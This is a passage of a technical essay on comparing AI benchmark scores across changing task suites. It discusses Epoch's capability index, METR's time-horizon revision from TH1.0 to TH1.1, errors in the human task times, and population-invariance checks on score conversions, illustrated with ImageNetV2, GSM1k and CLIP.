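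Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the capabilities of models that set a record when released. The fitting procedure chooses the date of the bend and the slope on each side. For the historical data, they counted the bend as an acceleration if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one.

The best fit bends in April 2024, where the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The acceleration ratio is 1.95, just short of the threshold.

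Ho and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the true trend. In a typical simulation, hundreds of models improve steadily and then speed up on a set date, while benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

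Ho and colleagues then simulated progress with no acceleration. The procedure falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an acceleration is as likely as not before the test, and the test never misses a real one, a positive result would raise the probability from 50% to only 72%. They therefore recommend the procedure as a way to flag periods for further study.

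Later analyses by Epoch AI support the historical finding. Using data extended back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated progress at about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward, but warned that estimates for pre-2023 models are highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of trend to the earlier part of each series and checking which best predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

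This may explain why the bend in the single line came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to reach the level of models that improved suddenly. If so, the date of the bend is a poor guide to when progress changed, and part of the steeper slope after it is a one-off gain.

The September 2026 edition gives 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The ratio of these rates, 2.3, is not directly comparable with 1.95 because it compares two kinds of model and the periods overlap by several months.

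Random error in the early scores is unlikely to account for all of this. In that edition, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier rose by 3.0 points a year, or by 7.3 if GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its interval. Both rates are less than half the 17.7 points a year between the anchors. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would match that rate only if GPT-4 scored about 107, close to LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model. But the interval depends on the scale being sound both before and after 2024, and there is a specific reason to question that.

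### When the benchmarks change near the break

Newer benchmarks replaced older ones at almost the same time as the pace changed. Ho and colleagues list 22 benchmarks from April 2024 or later. All the others they list date from 2022 or earlier, except GPQA Diamond, from November 2023. The early slope therefore depends mainly on the older benchmarks, while the later slope depends increasingly on the newer ones.

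This brings back the problem of an error in $b$, in a form that is harder to see. The capability gap between two recent models is the difference between their logits on a benchmark divided by the benchmark's slope. If one model scores 30% on a new benchmark and the next scores 60%, their logits differ by 1.25. With a true slope of 2, the second model is 0.63 units better, but with a fitted slope of 1, it appears 1.25 units better. If the fitted slopes of all the new benchmarks were half their true values, steady progress would appear to double in speed when those benchmarks replaced the old ones.

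Only models with informative scores on both generations could prevent such a mistake, and there may be few of them. For example, five models connect GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Older models tend to score near zero on new benchmarks, and evaluators often don't run newer models on old benchmarks that they would nearly max out. Small departures from the formula matter most when scores are near zero or near the maximum. If wrong answer keys limit a benchmark to 97% and nobody has corrected for it, a model that scores 92% is 5 points below the ceiling, but the fit places it 8 points below.

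If progress were steady, the fit would have to underestimate the new benchmarks' slopes by about half, relative to the old ones, to produce a ratio of 1.95. An error that large across so many benchmarks seems unlikely. A 20% error is more plausible and would turn a true ratio of about 1.6 into 1.95.

The source of the scores changed as well. In Epoch's current list, nearly all the benchmarks with scores reported by model developers are older ones, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Scores on most of the newer benchmarks come from Epoch's own runs or independent leaderboards. If developers chose more favourable conditions than independent evaluators did, older models would look too strong and the early slope could be wrong.

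The simulations do not test for any of this. Their benchmarks get harder at a constant rate through the break, and a simulated model is as likely to be tested on a benchmark from another year as on one from its own. Apart from noise, the scores follow the fitted formula exactly. The 38% false-positive rate therefore applies to a better-connected set of benchmarks than the real one. A more relevant simulation would keep the real release dates and the real pattern of missing scores, assume steady progress, generate scores from a curve slightly different from the fitted one, and count how often a ratio near 1.95 appears.

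A benchmark that covers both sides of the break with the same tasks avoids the problem, and the 2026 report lists the shortage of such benchmarks as its main limitation. Two of its four measures come from a single benchmark each. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated, but progress on WeirdML did not. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to tell a steady trend from an accelerating one. Progress on the combined mathematics measure accelerated too. That measure was fitted to individual questions instead of benchmark averages, so splitting a benchmark would not change the benchmark's weight, but it still depends on shared models to connect easy questions with hard ones.

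## Using human task time to connect old and new task suites

Epoch's index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. METR instead records how long skilled humans need for each task and uses that time as the task's difficulty, whichever suite the task comes from. If an hour-long task in a new suite is as hard for AI models as one in the old suite, an analyst can compare models that have never attempted the same task.

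METR has changed its task suite once and rerun some models on the new version, which gives some evidence of how closely this condition holds.

### From successes and failures to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come almost entirely from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

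To get the human times, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts over a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human baseline.

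Each model then attempts each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and tasks with a continuous score have a pass mark set at roughly human performance. For each model $m$, METR fits the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,(\ln h_m - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task. The fit chooses two numbers. One is $h_m$, the time horizon, which is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. The other is $\beta_m$, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.86 should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

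A note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$ as $h_m(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta_m}$. For the model above, the 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. The METR note also records a fitting error that METR corrected after publishing the figures compared below.

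The curve is the same one behind Epoch's index, with $\ln h_m$ as the model's capability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. But because the difficulties come from human task times, METR can fit each model separately. Unlike on Epoch's index, adding a new model therefore can't change the results for old ones, though changing the tasks or their human times still can.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons against release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models therefore raises every model's horizon together, which barely affects the slope.

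That protection depends on all the models taking the same suite. If tasks in the successor are as hard for models as tasks twice as long in the original, a series that switches to the successor will lose one doubling at the switch. If the mismatch varies with task length, the doubling time measured on the successor will change too.

Both errors fit the straight-line conversion used earlier, with logarithms in place of scores:

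$$\ln h_{\text{old}} = a + b\,\ln h_{\text{new}}$$

Human time connects the suites perfectly if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The doubling time on the new suite is $b$ times the doubling time on the old one.

### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the original estimates Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) and the January 2026 version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The method is the same, but the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's announcement, it removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that were left out of the original paper and later passed quality checks. METR also revised 53 tasks, changing the definition of 40 and the human time of 26, including 13 where it changed both. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new suite.

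Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or scoring that a model could exploit to pass. Faults like these led Epoch and OpenAI to audit their benchmarks. The changed human times matter for a different reason, because they alter the scale that is supposed to connect the two suites.

The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the original 14, and used estimates for the other 26. The intervals come from resampling tasks and attempts with the human times held fixed, so they narrow as METR adds tasks, even if the human times for the new tasks are uncertain.

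METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had TH1.0 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some models had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR published horizons on both versions for seven models:

| Model | TH1.0, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
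|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The two suites rank models in nearly the same order but differ on how much the models improved. On TH1.0, the later version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the version from eight months earlier. On TH1.1, the two versions have practically equal horizons.

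METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This is a weak test, because those intervals allow for an entirely new sample of tasks, while about two thirds of the new suite came from the old one in some form. Even so, the new estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, just below the old interval's lower limit of 4.0 minutes.

### Separating the tasks from the software

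METR changed its testing software at the same time. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing both at once could have left the same puzzle as the 1986 reading assessment, but METR ran some models under the old and new software on the same tasks. For three models it covered all four combinations, which gave these horizons in minutes:

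| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs caused most of the changes, and that the software contributed relatively little. This seems right for o3, whose horizon rose under both kinds of software. On the new tasks, the software changed its horizon by only 3%. The conclusion is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing either the tasks or the software alone would have cut its horizon from about 9 minutes to 6, and changing both cut it to 5, so the software's share of the drop depends on which change the analyst counts first.

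METR also compared Vivaria and Inspect task by task on the old suite. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR thinks its prompts and tools helped them perform slightly better. Only three tasks showed a significant difference. Two later models were tested only on the old tasks. With the switch to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270.

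Small differences like these can still affect a trend when they involve models near its ends. On the old tasks, the doubling time from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 is about 113 days under Vivaria and 102 under Inspect. This 9% drop is nearly half the size of the change METR reports for its whole trend since 2023. But it is based on two models, and some of it must be noise.

METR ran the new tasks on the first GPT-4 under Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so both of its horizons come from the old software. The switch to Inspect therefore can't explain why its horizon fell by a third. If Inspect would have lowered its score as it lowered GPT-4o's, running the new tasks under Inspect would have made the drop larger.

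### What happened to the trend

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with the three earliest points taken from TH1.0 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, but 20% is the fall in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rises by 26%, so the best horizon grows about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

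The TH1.1 series reuses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because METR had no new ones, so the agreement over the full period is less reassuring than it looks. Reusing them is probably reasonable. GPT-2's horizon of about 2 seconds depends on the very short tasks, and GPT-2 would presumably have failed nearly all of the 73 added tasks, which come from a collection whose tasks take at least a minute.

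Because of the borrowed points, the two full series start from the same place, and they also end close together. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate is only 11% higher on TH1.1, a small difference compared with the growth since 2019. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, both versions show about 13 doublings, one every 189 days on TH1.0 and every 187 days on TH1.1. The versions differ mostly in between, which barely affects a single trend line fitted over seven years. METR does report that the hybrid trend fits a straight line slightly less well.

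A claim about the average pace since 2019 therefore holds on both suites, but a claim about acceleration is much less secure. Changing the suite, without adding any new models, raised the pace since 2023 from 1.18 times the full-period pace on TH1.0 to 1.50 times on TH1.1. Both ratios understate any change of pace because the full period includes the years since 2023, but they can still be compared with each other.

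Two models, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025), are enough to show where the difference comes from. They were released 877 days apart. On TH1.0, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 138, which is 4.68 doublings, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, which is 5.93 doublings, or one every 148 days. GPT-4's lower horizon on TH1.1 and GPT-5's higher one each account for about half of the extra 1.26 doublings.

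The seven models are also enough to fit the conversion directly. Linear matching on the logarithms gives $b = 0.79$, with a standard error of about 5% by the formula given earlier. Multiplying the old doubling time of 165 days by 0.79 gives 130 days, almost exactly the doubling time METR found on the new suite. An analyst could use this conversion to put later TH1.1 horizons back on the old scale and continue the TH1.0 series.

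But without the two versions of GPT-4, a straight line fitted to the other five models gives $b = 0.94$. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is also nearly the same on both suites, at 115 days on TH1.0 and 113 on TH1.1. A conversion with $b = 0.79$ would therefore understate the pace of recent progress. The real relation looks curved, with horizons changing little at a few seconds, falling at a few minutes and rising at an hour or more. METR's table has no model measured on both suites between 8.5 and 56 minutes, where the change switches from a fall to a rise.

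METR attributes the new trend to a slightly different distribution of difficulty among the new tasks, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better and accepts a small change in what the suite measures, which is sensible for a tracker of current models. But human time alone was not enough to match the two suites, even though METR wrote both, used the same methods, and took all the new tasks from a collection it was already using.

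A stricter method would have been to select the new tasks so that, at each human task time, the paired models succeeded about as often on them as on the old tasks. But if the old suite was unrepresentative, the new one would then be unrepresentative in the same way. For example, if the old ten-minute tasks were unusually easy for models, the new ones would have to be too.

### Equal ratios of time may not be equal steps

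The curve METR fits assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the original data depart from this assumption, with success rates jumping between tasks of less than a minute and the longer HCAST tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing the linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

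That curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a half-hour task is not much harder for these models than a two-minute one. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This probably explains why the GPT-4 estimates were unstable. In a flat region, a small change in measured ability corresponds to a large change in horizon, much as a small change in score does near a benchmark's ceiling. GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-4 have horizons in that region, and they are the models whose estimated horizons fell by a third or more when METR changed the tasks or the software. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of about an hour, barely changed.

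It also affects how to read the trend since 2023, which starts inside the flat region and ends well beyond it. On the new tasks and software, the horizon doubled about every 82 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then every 113 days over the next nine months, up to Claude Opus 4.5. Under Fithian's curve, models improving at a steady pace would show this slowdown, but the four-fold uncertainty in some of the individual horizons could easily produce the same pattern.

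If the flat region is a property of software tasks in general, a new suite will have it too, and the comparison between suites is unaffected. If it's a property of the tasks METR chose, a new suite could have a flat region somewhere else, or none, and the doubling time would change with the suite. Fithian recommends publishing plots of the relation alongside any new time-horizon benchmark, which would let readers see whether the two curves match.

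### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, examines how errors in the human task times affect the results. METR's fit treats each time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or from a researcher's guess. ErnestScribbler let the times vary within their uncertainty and refitted the horizons and the trend.

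Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons changed much more. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish it, and failures are common on the longer tasks. In the original data, 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded.

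The doubling time changes little because these errors affect early and late models nearly equally. Even if the earliest horizon rose by 28% and the latest by 47%, total growth over the trend would increase by only a fifth of a doubling. But the errors would not cancel if the practice changed between suites. If METR had ignored failed attempts on the original suite and counted them on its successor, a series spanning both would jump by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a doubling, or about two months of progress at the recent pace.

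ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need. The horizons of later models, the ones that can do long tasks, would then be underestimated, and true progress would be faster than the trend shows.

The choice of people matters even more when it differs between suites. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code. AI agents' success on these repairs was in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Both sets of times are correct, but one measures how long the work takes someone new to the code and the other how long it takes someone who knows it. If the original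 suite used contractors' times and its successor used maintainers' times, every horizon would shrink by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which at 131 days per doubling would look like losing 10 to 18 months of progress.

Using task times from a different group of people can also change the measured pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose time ratings are meant to represent someone who already knows the project. For models from 2024, the doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the ratings may underestimate contractors' times most on the easier tasks. Weak models, which succeed only on easy tasks, would then have horizons that are far too short, while strong models' horizons would be more accurate. In the notation above, $b$ is about 0.5.

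Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks that take humans the same amount of time, models did worse on the messier ones, but success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. If that pattern continues, a messier successor would need a correction to $a$ but not to $b$.

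### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR now needs tasks well beyond the range of its original suite. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). If three people attempted one 40-hour task to time it, they would spend 120 hours, nearly 5% of all the human time that went into the original suite, and some of them would probably fail. A suite of week-long tasks will therefore have to rely heavily on estimated completion times.

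Estimates of human task time can distort the trend if their errors grow with the length of the task. Suppose the ratio of estimated to real time rises by 15% each time the real time doubles. Each real doubling then appears as 1.2 doublings, and the calculated doubling time is 17% too short.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, under a title that describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. In one task, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical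 arguments and did worse than people.

Tasks like these are a harder test of a common human-time scale than the tasks added in TH1.1. Designing an evaluation may take a researcher as long as building a piece of software, but whether a model has succeeded depends on the quality of its design, and people might judge that differently. And when every model fails a task, its human time is the only evidence of how hard it is, because the results don't show whether models are close to succeeding or years away.

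Fitting open-ended and programming tasks together would lower the time horizons of models that are weak at judgement, by an amount that depends on the mix of tasks. A later suite with a different mix would then give a different trend, even if all its human task times were exact. Fitting a separate trend to each kind of work would avoid this. The programming trend could continue from the older suites, and the open-ended trend would start afresh.

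Data from inside AI companies give some idea of how far apart two human-time scales can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by estimated human time:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these into approximate horizons if every task in a group is assigned the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other). The 50% horizon is then about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, but it is not far from the 131-day doubling time that METR found on its own tasks up to late 2025.

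The time horizons differ much more in length than in growth rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam compares 80% horizons on OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks with those he projects on METR's scale from models' scores on Epoch's index. He puts OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes, after some adjustments, and Google's at 9 minutes. His projections are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

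Much of the gap could arise because the scales use different people's time. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, the 5- to 18-fold ratio of contractor to maintainer time would reduce a 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam mentions a similar allowance of up to tenfold and considers it too small to close the gap. Messier work and errors in projecting a horizon from an index score could account for some of the remainder. Success also varies widely by type of work in OpenAI's data, where agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

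Naam's claim that the gap is widening is harder to explain by a difference between two groups of people, because a constant difference would leave the pace unchanged. A widening gap would require a difference that grows with task length, or slower progress on real research than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizons he uses are also short compared with most of the tasks in OpenAI's published breakdown. Between March and October, the 50% horizon calculated above grew 2.6-fold, while the same two groups of tasks imply that the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, from about 13 minutes to 16. Those 80% estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because the tasks used to calculate them all take at least two hours.

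## Checking that the conversion holds for every group of models

A conversion fitted to twenty models scored on both benchmarks describes those twenty on average. Analysts then apply it to later models, which may come from other developers or use other training methods. If the conversion already differs between groups within the twenty, there is little reason to expect the average to suit the next model. Population invariance, the equating requirement that the conversion be the same for every group, is therefore worth testing even when nobody claims the benchmarks are interchangeable.

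### Fitting each group separately

The test is to split the paired models into groups, fit the conversion to each group and compare the results. Splitting by developer can reveal differences in what companies train their models to do. Splitting by release period can reveal leakage, which mostly helps models released after the tasks became public. Splitting reasoning from non-reasoning models matters because long reasoning may help more on a successor with longer problems than it did on the original.

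Dorans and Holland introduced a measure of how far the groups' conversions differ, the root-mean-square difference. At a successor score $y$ it is

$$\text{RMSD}(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma_x}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,\big(x_g(y) - x(y)\big)^2}$$

where $x_g(y)$ is the converted score from group $g$'s own conversion, $x(y)$ is the one from the conversion fitted to all models, $w_g$ is the group's share of the models, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the original scores. A value of 0.15 means that the groups' conversions typically differ from the overall one by 15% of a standard deviation.

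Suppose developers A and B each have eight paired models. Both sets average 60% on the original benchmark, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both average 30% on the successor, with a standard deviation of 20 points for A and 12.5 for B. If $x$ is the original score and $y$ the successor score, linear matching gives $x = 30 + y$ for A, $x = 12 + 1.6y$ for B and $x = 24 + 1.2y$ for all sixteen models pooled.

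| Successor score | A's conversion | B's conversion | Overall conversion | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 50% | 44% | 48% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 76% | 72% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 84% | 0.32 |

At a successor score of 50%, the two groups' conversions are 4 points below and 8 points above the overall conversion. The mean of the squared differences is 40, its square root is 6.3 points, and dividing by 20 gives 0.32. Dorans and Holland's second measure averages the squared differences over all the successor scores before taking the root, which gives 0.26 here.

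This matters for claims about how fast scores are rising, but an analyst who only wants to know whether the best model improved can ignore it. A rise from 30% to 50% on the successor converts to 24 points on the original benchmark using the overall conversion, 20 using A's and 32 using B's. The overall conversion therefore overstates the trend slope by 20% if A makes all the record-setting models after the change, and understates it by 25% if B does.

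Small groups make the test noisy. With eight models per group and a correlation of 0.9, each group's $b$ has a standard error of about 16%, so even the large gap between 1.0 and 1.6 is only about 1.9 standard errors. The RMSD can't be negative, so chance pushes it above zero even when all groups share one conversion. *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures* (von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen, 2008) covers this problem for linear equating. With only a few AI models, it is simpler to shuffle the group labels a thousand times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

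Splitting models by release period can also mislead, because later models score higher. In the earlier example with eight paired models, suppose Models 1 to 4 came out before Models 5 to 8. Linear matching gives a slope of 2.31 for the early group and 0.61 for the late one, so the conversion appears to fail completely. On logits, the slopes are 0.95 and 1.08. Both groups follow nearly the same curve but cover different parts of it. The comparison therefore has to use either a scale on which the relation is nearly linear or groups whose scores overlap.

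Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. *Anchor Test Type and Population Invariance*, a study of educational tests, linked two tests through shared questions with unsuitable content and reports that the conversions agreed well across groups of students but were still not sound. The same can happen with AI models. If a code interpreter adds 5 points to every score on the original, as in the earlier example, every group's conversion will be equally wrong and the RMSD will be zero.

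### Predicting models left out of the fit

Another check is to fit the conversion without some of the paired models and predict their original scores. The choice of models to leave out determines what the check can detect. Leaving out the newest ones most closely matches how the conversion will be used.

A conversion fitted to older models might predict original scores of 70%, 78%, 82% and 88% for the four newest, which actually scored 66%, 73%, 78% and 82%. All four predictions are too high, by an average of 4.8 points, which suggests that the relation has changed. This is easy to miss because the predictions rank the four models correctly and each error on its own could be noise. The pattern would have been harder to see if the analyst had left out four models at random, because some of the newest would have helped to fit the conversion.

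Ho and colleagues related their capability scale to METR's time horizons by fitting a line to a random sample of about 60% of the models that had both, then validating it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted worse than guessing the average. This supports combining benchmarks, but both groups included early and late models, so it doesn't show that a line fitted to the early models would have worked for the late ones.

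Prediction errors can also be too coarse to show which shape a conversion should have. Ho and colleagues compared their S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two did about equally well in cross-validation, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points, but they convert scores near 0% or 100% differently enough to change an acceleration ratio.

### ImageNetV2

Researchers have occasionally built a new test to imitate a well-known one as closely as possible. Comparing scores on the two tests can show how real conversions vary between groups of models. If the imitation is perfect, every model should get the same score on both, apart from noise.

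One example is a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes. By 2019, developers had been improving models against the same test images for most of a decade, and part of the improvement might have applied only to those images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, a source of the original ones. They showed crowd workers both candidate photographs and original images, and recorded the share of workers who agreed that each image belonged to its class. They then sampled new images so that the distribution of these shares in each class matched that of the originals.

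Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, now called ImageNetV2, but their ranking barely changed. The scores lay close to a straight line, with each point gained on the original corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new set, and no family of models departed much from that line. This is strong evidence against the worry that developers had been fitting their models to particular test images. If they had, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones.

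The drop depended heavily on how Recht and colleagues chose the images. Scores fell by about 3 points on average when they kept only images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and rose by about 2 points when they used the images with the highest agreement.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later explained most of the drop. A limited number of workers judged each image, so the measured agreement was noisy, and the new candidates were of lower quality on average than the original images. When a new image and an original both measured 80% agreement, the new one's true agreement tended to be lower, because it was more likely to have reached 80% by chance. Matching images on measured agreement therefore produced a harder test. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained after correcting for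 this bias. The bias comes from the same regression towards the average that makes ordinary regression unsuitable for converting scores, and here it mainly affected $a$.

The line fitted in 2019 held for the models of the time, but it soon failed for a model trained in a new way. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from images and captions from the internet and could classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP and a standard network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on the original benchmark, but on ImageNetV2 CLIP scored 70.1% and ResNet-101 scored 64.3%. An analyst with only the ImageNetV2 scores and the 2019 line would have wrongly placed CLIP about 5 points above ResNet-101 on the original. Splitting the 2019 models into groups could not have predicted this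 error, because none of them were trained the way CLIP was.

### GSM1k

Another example is GSM1k, an imitation of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write more than a thousand new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched these to the originals on the number of solution steps, the size of the answer and how often people solved them. People who tried to pick out a new problem from a group of originals did little better than chance.

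This time the drops differed between families. The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, and the Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing and stayed near the top of the ranking, but a model that lost 10 points could fall behind others that had scored well below it on GSM8K. A revised version put the largest drop at 8 points, which shows that differences of this size are sensitive to the details of an evaluation.

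Leakage seems to explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to generate GSM8K's test problems word for word tended to have larger drops, but the relation was loose. Developers can also raise a score without training on the test problems, by training on similar ones or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark.

Given this result, someone converting GSM1k scores to the GSM8K scale would need one conversion for the leading developers' models and another for Phi and Mistral. Changing benchmarks would have had little effect on the trend in the best score, because the record-setting models scored about the same on both, but it might have disrupted the trend in the best small model's score.

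### Specialised models

Groups of models can differ even when developers pay no attention to a particular benchmark, because developers prioritise different kinds of work. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its fitted capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and less for tasks with images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

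Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, looks for such patterns across many benchmarks at once. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and the first component captures this general capability. A model that scores high on the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", is good at coding for its general level but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

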